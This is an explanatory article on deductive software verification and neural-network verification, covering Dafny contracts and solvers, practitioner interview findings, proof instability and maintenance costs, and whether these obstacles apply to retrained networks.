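# Will the obstacles to deductive verification of software also block formal guarantees for retrained neural networks?

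## What does it mean to prove something about a program, and about a neural network?

Formal verification means proving mathematically that a computer system does what a precise description requires of it. A test checks the system's result on one input, while a proof covers every permitted input. Engineers have long verified programs written by people. More recently, researchers have attempted the same for neural networks, whose behaviour comes from training on examples.

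Deductive verification is an established method for proving by logical inference that an ordinary program meets its specification. The specification states precisely what the program must do, usually as conditions on its inputs and outputs. *Toward Practical Deductive Verification* (Brugger, Denis and Müller, 2025) distinguishes the method from model checking, which explores a system's possible states algorithmically, and from lightweight bug-finding. It lists among the method's successes seL4, a small operating-system kernel, and an engine at Amazon Web Services that decides who may access what. Amazon's systems call that engine a billion times per second (Bakšys, Zetzsche and colleagues, *MINIF2F-DAFNY*, 2025).

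### One method and its contract

Dafny is a programming language with a built-in verifier. The following method, adapted from the official guide, *Getting Started with Dafny*, takes two whole numbers and returns one number above the first and one below it.

```
method Around(x: int, y: int) returns (above: int, below: int)
  requires 0 < y
  ensures below < x < above
{
  above := x + y;
  below := x - y;
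}
```

The "requires" line is the precondition, which the caller must guarantee. The "ensures" line is the postcondition, which the method must then satisfy. Together they form the method's contract, which is its specification.

To check it, Dafny works backwards from the postcondition through the body and computes what must hold at the start for the postcondition to hold at the end. Here that amounts to substitution. Putting x + y for "above" and x − y for "below" turns the postcondition into x − y < x < x + y. Bakšys and colleagues give the general form: for a precondition P, a body s and a postcondition Q, the tool computes the weakest precondition wp(s, Q) and then has to establish P ⇒ wp(s, Q). Verification engineers call this formula the verification condition. For the method above it reads

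0 < y ⇒ (x − y < x and x < x + y).

Dafny passes the negation of the formula to an SMT solver, typically Z3. An SMT solver is a program that determines whether any assignment of values satisfies a logical formula about things like numbers and arrays. Here it searches for whole numbers x and y with 0 < y for which either x − y ≥ x or x ≥ x + y. Both inequalities simplify to y ≤ 0, which contradicts 0 < y, so no such numbers exist and the solver returns "unsatisfiable". This proves the method correct for all of the infinitely many permitted inputs without running it.

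If the programmer leaves out the precondition, the negated formula has a solution. For example, when y = 0, "above" equals x instead of exceeding it. Dafny rejects the method without the precondition, and the guide uses this rejection to explain why the precondition is needed. A solver can also fail to reach either answer and report "unknown". *Partial Automation of Verification Condition Proving for Reflex Programs (Draft)* (2026) explains that this happens when the solver's reasoning procedures are incomplete or it hits a resource limit. An error message from Dafny can therefore mean either that the code violates the contract or that the contract holds but the prover failed to show it. According to the guide, telling these apart can be difficult.

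A proof also guarantees only what the specification states. The guide gives the example of a method meant to compute a number's absolute value, with the sole postcondition that the result is not negative. A body that always returns zero satisfies this postcondition.

### Where a person has to help

Substitution works for straight-line code but not for loops, because the verifier cannot determine in advance how many times a loop will run and must account for any number of passes. The proof therefore uses a loop invariant, a condition that holds when the loop begins and after every pass. A loop invariant is one kind of annotation, a fact that a person writes into the program to help the prover.

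A loop that starts a counter i at 0 and adds 1 while i < n, where n is not negative, ends with i equal to n. Dafny cannot prove even this simple fact unaided. It needs an invariant, a condition that holds when the loop starts and that every pass preserves. Dafny checks both properties, then combines the invariant with the fact that i < n is false when the loop ends. The invariant 0 ≤ i is too weak, because Dafny can then conclude only that i ≥ n. The invariant 0 ≤ i < n fails because the last pass raises i to n. The invariant 0 ≤ i ≤ n holds after every pass and, combined with i ≥ n, gives i = n. A suitable invariant must be weak enough for the loop to preserve and strong enough to prove the result, and finding one in a program of real size can take skill and time.

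Code without loops can need annotations too. One Dafny user interviewed for *On the Impact of Formal Verification on Software Development* (Mugnier, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reported a short method that multiplies a non-negative price by a factor between 0 and 1. Dafny fails to prove that the result is non-negative because the formula multiplies two variables, and the solver can't always decide that kind of arithmetic. The developer has to add an assertion about the sign of a product. Verus, a verifier for the language Rust, also uses contracts, invariants and assertions, and *VeruSteer* (2026) notes that this proof code disappears before compilation. It therefore doesn't slow the running program, but someone has to maintain the extra lines in the source file.

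In automated verifiers such as Dafny and Verus, a person writes annotations and an SMT solver looks for the proof. In proof assistants such as Rocq, Isabelle and Lean, the user constructs the proof step by step and the machine checks each step. Bakšys and colleagues illustrate the contrast with a problem from the 1959 International Mathematical Olympiad, which asks for a proof that 21n + 4 and 14n + 3 never share a factor greater than 1. Dafny verifies the statement with an empty proof, while the Lean proof they print beside it, which an AI system generated, spells out a chain of algebraic rewritings. Dafny proved 95 of the 244 test problems in their collection (39%) without hints. A language model can now write the hints instead of a person, and those written by Claude Opus 4.6 raised the share to 63%. The hints are part of the proof regardless of who writes them, and the proof depends on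 their fitting the program.

### A network as a function

A neural network is also a program, made up of layers of simple units. Each unit takes a weighted sum of the values in the previous layer, adds a constant called the bias, and applies a fixed function to the result, z. The most common function is the rectified linear unit, or ReLU, defined by ReLU(z) = max(0, z). A unit is called active when z is positive, in which case it outputs z, and inactive when z is negative, in which case it outputs 0. If V is the list of values in one layer, the next layer's values are ReLU(WV + B), where the matrix W holds the weights and B holds the biases.

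Training sets the numbers in W and B. After that they are constants, and the network is a fixed mathematical function. Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025), in *No Soundness in the Real World*, write it as f(x; θ), where x is the input and θ is all the weights and biases. Retraining, which includes fine-tuning an existing network on new data, changes the values in θ and therefore the function. The code that multiplies the matrices can stay identical, in which case a software engineer comparing the two versions line by line would find changes only in the data file, where almost every value would differ.

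Albarghouthi (2021), in *Introduction to Neural Network Verification*, also points out that networks have essentially no loops. Values flow from input to output once. Recurrent networks, which process sequences, appear to loop, but the number of passes equals the length of the input, so one can write the passes out one after another. This makes proof considerably simpler, because a program without loops needs no loop invariants.

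The usual claim about a network has the same form as a contract, in which every input x that satisfies a precondition P must give an output f(x) that satisfies a postcondition Q. Cordeiro, Daggitt and colleagues write this as P(x) ⇒ Q(f(x)) for all x in *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025). An input that satisfies P but whose output violates Q is a counterexample, and one counterexample refutes the claim. A network verifier tries to prove or refute such a claim automatically for one fixed network. The field's annual competition, which Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues describe in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (2026), uses the same method as Dafny. Each specification file lists the conditions a counterexample must meet, and a verifier proves the property by showing that they cannot all be met. For each problem,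 entrants receive a network, a precondition and postcondition, and a time limit, but no annotations.

Albarghouthi argues that we can't prove an image classifier correct, because nobody can define mathematically what it is to recognise a cat. Researchers instead try to prove properties they can define. The most studied is local robustness, which means that the network's answer stays the same for all inputs within a small distance of a given one. For a greyscale picture of a handwritten digit, with 784 pixels whose values run from 0 to 1, P might say that every pixel lies within 0.1 of its value in the original picture, and Q that the network assigns the same digit as before. This property covers only inputs close to that one picture, and it can hold even if the network assigns the wrong digit.

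Controllers allow more informative specifications. The usual example is ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Its developers originally stored its advice in a lookup table of more than 2 gigabytes. That size was a concern for certified aircraft hardware, so they explored neural networks as a compact replacement. In *Reluplex*, Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) proved properties of an early prototype of these networks. The 45 networks together need less than 3 megabytes. The system chooses among them based on the previous advice and the time left until the two aircraft lose vertical separation. Each network takes five inputs (the distance to the intruding aircraft, two angles and two speeds), passes them through 300 ReLU units in six layers, and returns five scores, one for each possible piece of advice. The options are "clear of conflict", weak left, strong left,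 weak right and strong right, and the system gives the one with the lowest score.

One ACAS Xu property is that the network never advises "clear of conflict" when the intruder is straight ahead and approaching. Katz and colleagues proved this for all 42 networks it covers. Another property is that "clear of conflict" never gets the worst of the five scores when the intruder is distant and much slower. Their tool found counterexamples for 35 networks, but the behaviour turned out to be acceptable because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advice. These networks are tiny by present standards, with about 13,000 weights and biases each, but they were still a regular benchmark in the 2026 competition.

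### A proof for two units

A much smaller network shows how such a proof goes. It has one input, two ReLU units and one output:

f(x) = ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − 1).

Both units give the input a weight of 1. Their biases are 0 and −1, and the output is the first unit's value minus the second's. The claim to prove is that if 0 ≤ x ≤ 2 (P), then f(x) ≤ 1.5 (Q).

The approach that takes the least computation is to pass the whole interval of inputs through the network and record the smallest and largest value each part could take. With x in [0, 2], the first unit's output lies in [0, 2]. The second unit receives x − 1, which lies in [−1, 1], so its output lies in [0, 1]. Subtracting the second unit's minimum from the first unit's maximum gives f ≤ 2 − 0 = 2. This bound exceeds 1.5, so the proof attempt fails.

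The claim is still true. The bound is loose because it assumes that the first unit outputs 2 and the second outputs 0 on the same input, but the first requires x = 2 and the second requires x ≤ 1. The looseness comes from the second unit, whose input may be positive or negative in the region examined. This makes it an undecided ReLU ("unstable" in the literature). Splitting the region at x = 1 fixes whether the unit is active on each piece. On the left piece the second unit is inactive and f(x) = x, which is at most 1. On the right piece both units are active and f(x) = x − (x − 1) = 1. The maximum over the whole region is therefore 1, so the claim holds with some margin.

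| Inputs x | ReLU(x) | ReLU(x − 1) | f(x) from intervals alone | f(x) from the formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| [0, 2] | [0, 2] | [0, 1] | [−1, 2] | depends on the piece |
| [0, 1] | [0, 1] | 0 | [0, 1] | x |
| [1, 2] | [1, 2] | [0, 1] | [0, 2] | 1 |

The result in the last row of the table depends on more than the cut. Plain intervals still give an upper bound of 2 on the right piece, because they do not record that both units depend on the same x. The proof works there because each unit has become a simple linear expression and the x cancels. Intervals would also work with another cut, since they give an upper bound of exactly 1.5 on both [1, 1.5] and [1.5, 2]. Verifiers constantly have to choose between computing tighter bounds, which takes more work, and cutting regions more finely. Branch and bound, the main method of network verifiers, automatically alternates between bounding and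 splitting.

A verifier is sound if it never reports a false property as proved, and complete if, given enough time, it always either proves the property or finds a counterexample. The interval calculation is sound because the true output always lies inside the computed range, but it is incomplete because it could neither prove the true bound of 1.5 nor refute it. *FAME* (2026) calls this outcome a "don't know" state. Splitting makes the method complete for ReLU networks. Once every undecided unit is fixed as active or inactive, the remaining problem is linear and standard methods can solve it, though Katz and colleagues note that n units can produce as many as 2ⁿ cases. If the claim had been f(x) ≤ 0.9, a complete verifier would have to return a counterexample such as x = 1, where f(x) = 1.

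Soundness is easy to lose. One could evaluate f at a thousand points between 0 and 2, find no value above 1, and conclude that the claim holds. The conclusion would be correct for this network, but the method guarantees nothing about the points in between. SobolBox, an entrant in the 2026 competition, combines sampling with numerical optimisation in roughly this way, and its developer describes its "unsatisfiable" answers as high-confidence but unsound. Rounding creates a subtler gap. Verifiers normally reason about f in exact arithmetic, but a deployed network rounds its numbers at every step, and Szász and colleagues show that a proof about the exact network can fail for the deployed one.

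Everything in the two-unit proof is familiar from deductive verification. A Dafny method with two "if" statements could compute the same f, and an SMT solver would prove its verification condition immediately. The fields differ in the size of their problems. Katz and colleagues gave the SMT solver Z3 eight simple queries about ACAS Xu networks, with a limit of four hours, and it solved none of them. This is why neural networks have their own verifiers.

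### After a change

Dafny checks a method's callers against its contract and ignores its body, so a programmer who rewrites the body and keeps the contract leaves the callers' proofs intact. The rewritten method needs a new proof. If it contains a loop, the old invariant may no longer fit, and somebody then has to find another. Brugger and colleagues conclude from their interviews with practitioners that keeping proofs valid while software evolves is a major barrier with no mature solutions.

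The network's proof has no invariant to repair. Nobody had to think of the cut at x = 1, because it follows from the weights. The second unit has a bias of −1, so it switches where x − 1 = 0. Retraining would change that bias, and probably every other number in the network, so the table above would no longer describe the network. A verifier could produce a new table without human help, instantly for two units but with far more computation for 300 or for millions. People wrote parts of the program's proof and have to maintain them, whereas a machine computed the network's proof and can do so again.

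## What do practitioners say holds deductive verification back?

Keeping hand-written parts of a proof up to date is one of several burdens that practitioners describe. Two research groups published interviews with practitioners in October 2025. Brugger and colleagues interviewed 30 people from 17 institutions, who used 27 verification tools between them. Mugnier and colleagues interviewed 14 people who had worked on Dafny projects of more than 500 lines. In *Formal Verification in Automotive Industry*, Nyberg, Gurov and colleagues (2018) look back on eight years of trials at the truck maker Scania and admit that they had so far failed to introduce formal techniques on a larger scale.

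Brugger and colleagues based their hour-long interviews on eight questions, including which parts of verification take the most time and what stops wider adoption. They then labeled passages of the transcripts, grouped the labels into themes and checked the themes against the transcripts, a method called thematic analysis. They left out one interviewee who lacked experience with deductive verification, so their counts are out of 29.

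| What interviewees said | Interviewees (of 29) |
|---|---|
| Verification takes a lot of expertise | 19 |
| Automated verifiers are too slow | 16 |
| Proofs are hard to maintain | 12 |
| Verification works only where requirements are well defined | 11 |
| The cost may exceed the benefit | 10 |
| Automated verifiers are black boxes | 9 |
| Proofs break after trivial changes (proof instability) | 8 |
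| Users want fine-grained control over the verifier | 5 |

The paper derives five barriers from these and other remarks. The benefits of verification often don't justify its costs. Writing specifications and annotations adds a lot of work. Verification also requires expertise and an unusual way of thinking. Automation both helps and hinders, and proofs are hard to maintain as code changes.

### Cost and specification

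One interviewee called verification "ridiculously expensive". In *From Formal Methods to Fuzzing and Back*, Donaldson (2026), a computer scientist at Imperial College London, gives the example of the seL4 kernel. Its developers wrote about 165,000 lines of proof in the proof assistant Isabelle for 8,700 lines of C code. Automated verifiers need less proof code, but Mugnier and colleagues cite earlier work in which it still reached ten times the length of the program.

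Practitioners are therefore selective about what they verify. In interviews by Brugger and colleagues, 22 of the 29 practitioners cited how critical the software is as a key factor in whether verification is useful, and 13 recommended or reported combining it with other methods such as testing. At Scania, the case for spending more was weak because the industry's safety standard, ISO 26262, recommends formal verification but does not require it.

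Part of the money goes on working out what to prove. One interviewee said the bottleneck was getting a programmer's intent "out of the head" and into written form, and Brugger and colleagues were surprised to find that in some projects this was harder than the proof. In the Scania trials, for example, the software module that controls a truck's dual-circuit steering came with 27 requirements in ordinary language. Fourteen were specific to the module and stated what its outputs should be for given inputs. The engineers proved ten of these with VCC, a verifier for C code, and ran out of time for the other four. In the process, they found two requirements that seemed to contradict each other.

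A second Scania module calculates torque losses. The engineers wanted to prove that a sum of several losses stays within a given interval, but they could not, because VCC could not reason about floating-point numbers and the module had no precise specification. In all the trials, the written requirements were so ambiguous that the engineers had to read the code or the model behind it to interpret them. Nyberg and colleagues concede that they may therefore have verified only that the software does what it does, rather than what somebody intended.

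Even a careful specification can differ from what users rely on. One of the Dafny users tested a verified replacement extensively with random inputs and then ran it alongside the production system. Over the following months, the team still found seven or eight differences between the two systems' answers.

Annotations are the other half of this barrier. Only two of the 29 interviewees named loop invariants, the difficulty textbooks emphasize, as a particular problem. Eight named quantifiers, which are statements about every member of a collection, such as every entry in a list. An SMT solver has to guess which members to apply such a statement to, and programmers add hints to guide it. Network proofs need no loop invariants, but this removes less of the trouble practitioners report than one might expect.

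### Expertise

Nineteen of the 29 interviewees said that verification takes a lot of expertise, and one of them called it "many orders of magnitude" harder than writing software. Nine of the 29 said that it also requires a different way of thinking from ordinary programming. A separate study, *What Challenges Do Developers Face When Using Verification-Aware Programming Languages?* (Oliveira, Mendes and Carreira, 2025), also found steep learning curves and poor usability, based on 1,420 questions from the programmers' forum Stack Overflow and a survey of 31 practitioners.

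How hard developers find Dafny to learn depends on their background. Mugnier and colleagues divide their Dafny users into formal-first developers, who were experts in formal methods before applying them to real software, and engineering-first developers, who were experienced programmers before taking up verification. Formal-first developers found Dafny simple, and one had learned it "on the fly". Engineering-first developers found it hard to learn and sometimes doubted it was worth the effort. When a proof failed, formal-first developers often wanted to find the root cause, while engineering-first developers might prefer a suggested fix that let them move on.

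Most programmers in industry resemble the second group or are even less prepared. At Scania, few of the engineers who wrote embedded software had studied computer science, and the most common background was mechanical engineering. Master's students did much of the verification there for their theses, with help from researchers, and it took several months.

This barrier has probably changed the most since the interviews. Mugnier and colleagues finished theirs in March 2025, and eight of Brugger and colleagues' 29 interviewees were still looking forward to using AI to generate specifications and proofs. Donaldson dates "a step change" in formal proof to the language models of late 2025. With their help he completed a sizeable proof in Lean, which he had never used before. *LLM-Assisted Verification in Dafny* (2026) describes a ten-step workflow in which a language model proposes invariants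 and lemmas, writes proofs and interprets the verifier's errors, while a person reviews the model's proof goals and directs the strategy. The need for someone who can write invariants has therefore shrunk, but someone still has to judge whether the specification is the right one.

### Automation as help and hindrance

Users of proof assistants complained to Brugger and colleagues about too little automation. Users of automated verifiers also wanted more automation, but they complained about what they already had too. One was annoyed by any proof that took over ten seconds. Others described a solver that returns "I don't know" with no way to find out why.

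Verification tools are fast partly because people have already done some of the work. VCC checked the whole Scania steering module in 165 seconds by taking one function at a time and relying on handwritten contracts for the others. To avoid writing contracts, the engineers tried inlining, which means copying a function's body into the place that calls it. After they had inlined just a few functions, some runs failed to finish within hours.

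Proof instability adds to the difficulty. One Dafny user passed one more element along in the program's state, "and all the proofs would just stop working". Others had seen proofs fail after an update to Dafny or to the solver Z3, or on a different machine. The problem usually starts with the amount of information sent to the solver. Along with the claim, Dafny sends facts from the surrounding code, some of them irrelevant to it, and a query can run to gigabytes. Because the solver searches by rules of thumb, a slight change in the query can redirect the search and make it exceed its time limit.

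Mugnier and colleagues found that developers had added a phase to their work to deal with this, called proof hardening. Developers rewrite a proof that already passes so that it will keep passing, which offsets some of the labour that automation saves. They split the proof into smaller lemmas, add assertions that shorten the solver's search and hide definitions it doesn't need. Some also cap the solver's effort so that a proof fails early if it becomes too hard, but nobody had a reliable way to choose the cap, and two people had to keep raising it. One participant wanted Dafny "to be as stupid as possible", preferring to spell out every step if that made the proofs easy to check.

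Three of the 14 Dafny users had never encountered a brittle proof, probably because their proofs were simple. Three others reported significant delays, including one whose refactoring took a month. Donaldson points to similar trouble at Amazon Web Services, where engineers on the verified authorisation engine reported that brittleness increased as the code grew, until it delayed deployments. The Dafny users nevertheless noted that the tool had improved over time, and several thought enough discipline could solve the problem.

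### When the code changes

Proof maintenance came up in 12 of the 29 interviews. Brugger and colleagues report a consensus that people should verify "frozen" code, meaning code that has stopped changing. This conflicts with other advice from the interviews, to begin verification early, while the design can still adapt to it. Limiting verification to frozen code would also rule out much commercial software. At Scania, for example, some part of the vehicles going into production, typically software, changed every week.

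Only four of the 29 practitioners interviewed mentioned maintainability when they explained how they decide where to apply verification. That is too few to call a consensus, or to establish that practitioners generally avoid verifying code that changes. The advice to avoid such code is still plausible, and one addition to seL4 took about a person-year of renewed proof work.

The Dafny users gave nearly the opposite account, which Mugnier and colleagues contrast with the conventional wisdom that verified code is difficult to change. Several participants valued verification because it showed them at once what a change would break. If a programmer edits a function and a proof elsewhere fails, the failed proof shows which behaviour the edit affected. Engineering-first developers particularly liked this. Because the verifier would catch any departure from the specification, they could also attempt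 optimisations that one participant said ordinary developers would never consider. Two participants removed run-time checks on a function's arguments after proving that every caller passed valid ones.

The two accounts are compatible because they concern different kinds of change. An optimisation changes the code but not the specification, so programmers can check the new code against the old specification. A new feature changes the specification too, so somebody has to rewrite the contracts and proofs that depended on the old one. The benefit also comes only after a team has completed a first verified version. And it depends on stable proofs, because if proofs regularly fail for no good reason, a programmer can no longer treat a failure as evidence that the latest edit broke something.

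A proof can also keep passing when it should fail. Verified programs often call outside libraries, whose contracts the verifier assumes without checking. One Dafny user described a case in which "the actual code was changed but the contracts were not". The verifier reported no error because it never examined the library. The same thing would happen if a verified program called a neural network under an assumed contract and somebody retrained the network without checking the contract again.

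### How far to trust the interviews

Neither group of interviewees is representative of the software industry. Of Brugger and colleagues' 30 interviewees, 14 were students, mostly doctoral, and 13 were senior researchers. Only nine had an industrial affiliation, and 17 helped to develop tools that they used. Brugger and colleagues acknowledge that such people may be too optimistic about verification, but add that 27 of the interviews dealt with projects in industrial settings. Mugnier and colleagues' group leans more towards working engineers, with eight of the 14 listed as software engineers or computer scientists. Both teams recruited largely through personal contacts and referrals, which tends to miss people who tried verification and gave up. Those people might have ranked the obstacles differently.

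The counts also show only how many people mentioned each obstacle. Nobody measured how many hours or how much money each one consumed. Sixteen people mentioned speed and five asked for finer control, but control isn't necessarily a third as important. What people mention also depends on the questions. No question in the script that Brugger and colleagues used mentions maintenance, so the 12 people who raised it were answering a broader question, and little can be inferred from the silence of the other 17. Mugnier and colleagues did ask about maintenance, which may be one reason they heard about its benefits as well as its costs.

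Users of other formal methods can have a different experience. Chiari (2025) studied Verum Dezyne, a framework that companies such as Philips use for embedded software, and found that it did not disrupt existing processes and that ordinary engineering practices, such as breaking a system into parts, easily dealt with problems of scale. The barriers that Brugger and colleagues list therefore belong to deductive verification as practised up to 2025, and may not apply to formal methods in general.

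Neither of the 2025 interview studies included questions about neural networks, and there appears to be no published interview study of people who formally verify learned components. The closest studies are about other work. *An investigation of challenges encountered when specifying training data and runtime monitors* (Heyn and colleagues, 2023) draws on interviews with ten people about safety-critical machine learning. Habibullah, Gay and colleagues interviewed 19 people at five companies about requirements for perception systems in driving. *An Investigation into Maintenance Support for Neural Networks* (2025) reports four interviews about testing, debugging and repairing networks, but not about proofs.

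The available evidence instead comes from people who have verified a network themselves. *Vancomycert* (2026), a case study of a drug-delivery system, reports that training the network, deriving its properties and proving them took enough time to limit the appeal to industry where no safety-critical property is at stake. The time required is a familiar obstacle in software verification too. *Creating a Formally Verified Neural Network for Autonomous Navigation* (2024) describes the work as "qualitatively different from traditional formal verification". The team had trouble deciding which regions of the input space a property should cover, and spent substantial effort installing the tools and connecting them to the network. Two reports are too few to show what is typical, but neither suggests that the obstacles to verifying software disappear for neural networks.

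### The five barriers as questions about learned components

For a learned component that its owners keep retraining, the barriers become questions that experiments can help to answer:

- Which components justify the cost of a proof, and how much of that cost returns with every retraining?
- Can anyone state what the network should do precisely enough to prove it?
- Does an automatic verifier remove the need for specialists, or do they now have to choose the network's architecture, the property and the tool's settings?
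- When a verifier runs out of time, can an engineer find out why and help it, and can a change that leaves the network's behaviour the same turn a success into a failure?
- After retraining, how much of the old proof can a verifier reuse, and can an engineer learn from a failed proof what the retraining broke?

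## Why do software proofs break when code changes, and what does repair cost?

Proof maintenance covers several problems. An annotation may no longer fit after the code changes, or the specification can change. An assumption about unverified code can become false, which may produce no error message. The solver can also fail even though nothing that matters to the proof has changed. These problems have different remedies, which take very different amounts of work.

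### An annotation no longer fits the code

The following loop adds up the whole numbers from 1 to n, where n is not negative. The postcondition is 2s = n(n + 1).

```
i := 0;
s := 0;
while i < n
  invariant 0 <= i <= n
  invariant 2*s == i*(i + 1)
{
  i := i + 1;
  s := s + i;
}
```

When the loop ends, i equals n, which turns the second invariant into the postcondition. Suppose a programmer makes the loop count down. It starts i at n and, while i > 0, adds i to s and then subtracts 1 from i. The result is the same for every n, and the contract is still correct. But before the first pass s is 0 and i is n, so the invariant 2s = i(i + 1) is false whenever n is positive, and Dafny reports an error even though the program is correct. To repair the proof, someone has to work out the new invariant 2s = n(n + 1) − i(i + 1), which means that s is the sum of the numbers from i + 1 to n.

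Proof assistants have a similar problem, because the steps of a proof often depend on how the code is written. In *How Stable Are LLM-Generated Proofs Under Program Refactoring?*, Mandiga and Li (2026) mechanically rewrote small Lean programs with specifications, then rechecked the old proofs without editing them. Lean certified that each new version gave the same result as the original on every input. When the rewrite moved code into a new helper function, the hand-written proofs still worked only 4.3% of the time on average. Nearly all of them begin by replacing the function's name with its definition. After the rewrite, that definition is just a call to the helper, so the next step of the proof has nothing to simplify.

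Most of these failures were trivial to repair. Mandiga and Li tried changing a single identifier on 54 of them, and this fixed 51. The programs with hand-written proofs had a median length of one line, so neither figure is strong evidence about large systems. But the figures do show that proofs can break often and still be easy to repair.

### The specification changes

The method Around from the first section takes x and y, requires y to be positive, and returns one number above x and one below. Suppose users also want to pass y = 0. The programmer relaxes the precondition to 0 ≤ y and the postcondition to below ≤ x ≤ above. The body satisfies the new contract without any edits.

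The proof fails in the code that calls the method. A caller that divides by above − x needs that difference to be positive, and the new contract no longer guarantees it. The proof fails even if the caller passes only positive values of y, because Dafny relies on the method's contract and ignores its body. Somebody has to decide whether to add a stronger guarantee for positive y, make the caller handle zero, or abandon the change. A prover can check any of these choices, but the right one depends on what the users want.

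*AI-Assisted Completion of CertiGC Proofs* (Wang, 2026) describes the same problem on a larger scale. CertiGC is a verified garbage collector, a program that reclaims memory another program no longer uses. It groups objects by age and can collect the young ones without examining the old ones. The original proof relied on the invariant that no old object points to a younger one, which held because programs could not modify an object after creating it.

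Then the developers decided to let programs modify existing objects. A program could now make an old object point to a new one, and a collector that examined only young objects could miss the new object even though the program still needed it. The developers made the system record such pointers in a list for the collector to check. The proof needed a weaker invariant, that every pointer from an old object to a younger one is on the list. This affected the proofs about the C code, the mathematical model of the collector and the final theorem. Keeping the old invariant would have been easier, but the proof would have covered only programs that never used the new feature.

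### An assumption about unverified code becomes false

When a proof fails, people at least know to investigate. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) gives an example where there might be no such warning. A bug in matplotlib, a Python library for drawing charts, cut off parts of some histograms. The verified fix computes the edges of the chart from a list of points returned by an older function. Ma and colleagues did not verify that function. They wrote an axiom, a statement that Lean accepts without proof, saying that the function returns every point in order when it runs in a certain mode.

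If a later release of matplotlib dropped some points in that mode, charts could be cut off again. Lean would still accept the proof, because the axiom in the proof file would be unchanged.

Proof can't catch this kind of failure, so Ma and colleagues use tests. They run the real function on random inputs and on inputs an AI agent chose to try to violate the axiom, and they reject the axiom after a single violation. A team could repeat the tests after every release, but they would still cover only some inputs.

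The seL4 kernel depends on assumptions of this kind too. Trustworthy Systems, the research group behind it, lists 1,200 lines of assembly and start-up code as unverified. Klein and colleagues explain in *Comprehensive Formal Verification of an OS Microkernel* (2014) that the kernel's security proofs also assume direct memory access is disabled. Direct memory access lets devices read and write memory without going through the processor, and no proof will fail if an engineer enables it.

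An outdated assumption can also survive in a verified project. Rocq accepted CertiGC's main theorem on 29 April 2026. Two days later, an audit found that the specification of the C code still required that no old object point to a younger one. Every proof had passed, but the guarantee for the C code excluded the behaviour that the developers had set out to support.

### The solver fails on an equivalent formula

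A guide by Dafny's developers demonstrates proof instability with a function that adds two rational numbers. Dafny 3.13.1 verifies the function. If the programmer adds an unused variable that stores x + y, Dafny can no longer prove the postcondition. The original function also fails to verify in Dafny 4, which comes with a different version of the solver Z3. Neither change affects what the function returns.

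The guide's first repair adds two assertions with intermediate steps of the algebra, which is enough for Dafny 4.3.0 to accept the proof. But when the developers ran the proof five times with random changes to names and ordering, two runs failed. They then moved the steps into three separate lemmas, each with access only to the facts it needed, and all five runs passed.

In *Mariposa*, Zhou, Bosamiya and colleagues (2023) measured how common this is. They collected 17,043 queries (the formulas that verifiers send to the solver) from six finished projects. For each query, they generated variants with the same meaning by shuffling the order of the assertions, renaming the symbols, or changing the solver's random seed. A query with 100 assertions has about 10¹⁵⁸ orderings, so they sampled 60 variants of each kind. They gave the solver 60 seconds for each variant.

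They classed a query as stable if the solver proved at least 95% of its variants, unsolvable if it proved fewer than 5%, and unstable in between. They used statistical tests to allow for the small samples, and also counted a query as unstable if the three kinds of variant led to different verdicts.

With the newest version of Z3 at the time, 2.6% of the queries were unstable. The share was highest, at 5.0%, in a Dafny version of Komodo, a program that isolates sensitive software from the rest of a computer. A partial reimplementation of Komodo in a more restricted logic had only 0.5%. The lowest share was about 0.2%, in a compiler whose developers had worked hard to make their proofs stable. When Zhou and colleagues raised the solver's time limit to 150 seconds on two of the projects, the unstable share stayed about the same.

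Three of the six projects were noticeably less stable on newer versions of the Z3 solver than on older ones. Between two versions released less than a year apart, 285 queries went from stable to unstable. Zhou and colleagues searched the 1,453 changes made to Z3 between those versions and attributed 192 of the 285 cases to two of those changes. Both were a few lines long and affected how Z3 orders the alternatives in an "or" statement.

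Shah, Zhou and colleagues report in *Instability Track for SMT-COMP* that a later study found a rate of about 1% for projects written in Verus. They note that all these figures come from finished projects, and they expect more instability during development.

At a rate of 1%, a project with 10,000 queries has 100 unstable ones. If a solver upgrade disturbs every query and each unstable one has a 5% chance of failing, which is at the low end of Mariposa's range, the team should expect five failures. The chance of having none is 0.95¹⁰⁰, or about 0.6%. If each unstable query has a 50% chance of failing, the team should expect 50 failures. An ordinary edit that affects 100 queries would reach only one unstable query on average, so everyday work would often go smoothly, while an upgrade would almost always break something. This rough estimate assumes that failures are independent and that an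 upgrade behaves like a random variation of the query.

Some of the repair work can be automated. *Cazamariposas* (Zhou, Shah and colleagues) presents a tool that compares two variants of an unstable query, one that the solver can prove and one that it can't. The tool looks for a quantifier that the solver applied too often, or not often enough, in the failed attempt. It then edits the query to address that quantifier and tests whether the result is stable. It repaired 70% of 615 unstable queries from 12 projects, and 87% of those repairs involved a single quantifier. In one Verus lemma, the cause of the instability was an irrelevant function from another library. The file imported 27 libraries, so a developer would have had little idea where to look.

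At that rate, the tool would deal with about 70 of the 100 unstable queries in the example. But it edits the formula, not the source code, so a developer still has to make the corresponding change to the program.

Better solvers could remove much of the problem. In *A Conjecture Regarding SMT Instability* (2025), Cebeci, Bjørner and colleagues propose that most of the instability people experience comes from fixable engineering faults rather than theoretical limits. They examined 11 unstable queries by hand. Bugs in Z3 caused the instability in six, unsuitable settings in two, and users' mistaken expectations about how the solver treats certain hints in three. Three patches fixed all six queries affected by bugs, and some that had timed out at 60 seconds then finished in less than one.

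The eleven queries were not chosen systematically, so we can't infer from them how much instability has such causes. Diagnosis also took several person-days per query, after a few months of training. But the Mariposa results give the conjecture some support, since two small changes to Z3 caused two-thirds of the regressions between those versions. Dafny's developers consider brittleness unavoidable in theory, but they too think it can be greatly reduced in practice.

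### What changes cost on seL4

The seL4 kernel has 8,700 lines of C and about 600 lines of assembly. Its proof, including supporting libraries, is about 200,000 lines of Isabelle. Designing and writing the kernel took about 2.2 person-years, while the proof took about 20, with 9 spent on general tools and libraries and 11 on the proof of seL4 itself. In 2009, the developers reported how much effort it took to verify the kernel again after several changes. The last row of the table adds a later change that Klein and colleagues describe.

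| Change | Extent of the change | Work to restore the proofs |
|---|---|---|
| Local optimisations | Small, with no effect on observable behaviour | Low, and roughly in proportion to the size of the change |
| A system call that combines existing calls | One day to design and write | Less than a person-week |
| Interrupts, page tables and address spaces | Altered 12% of the code in the kernel's prototype and added 37% | 1.5 to 2 person-years |
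| Reply capabilities | Less than 5% of the code | About 1 person-year |
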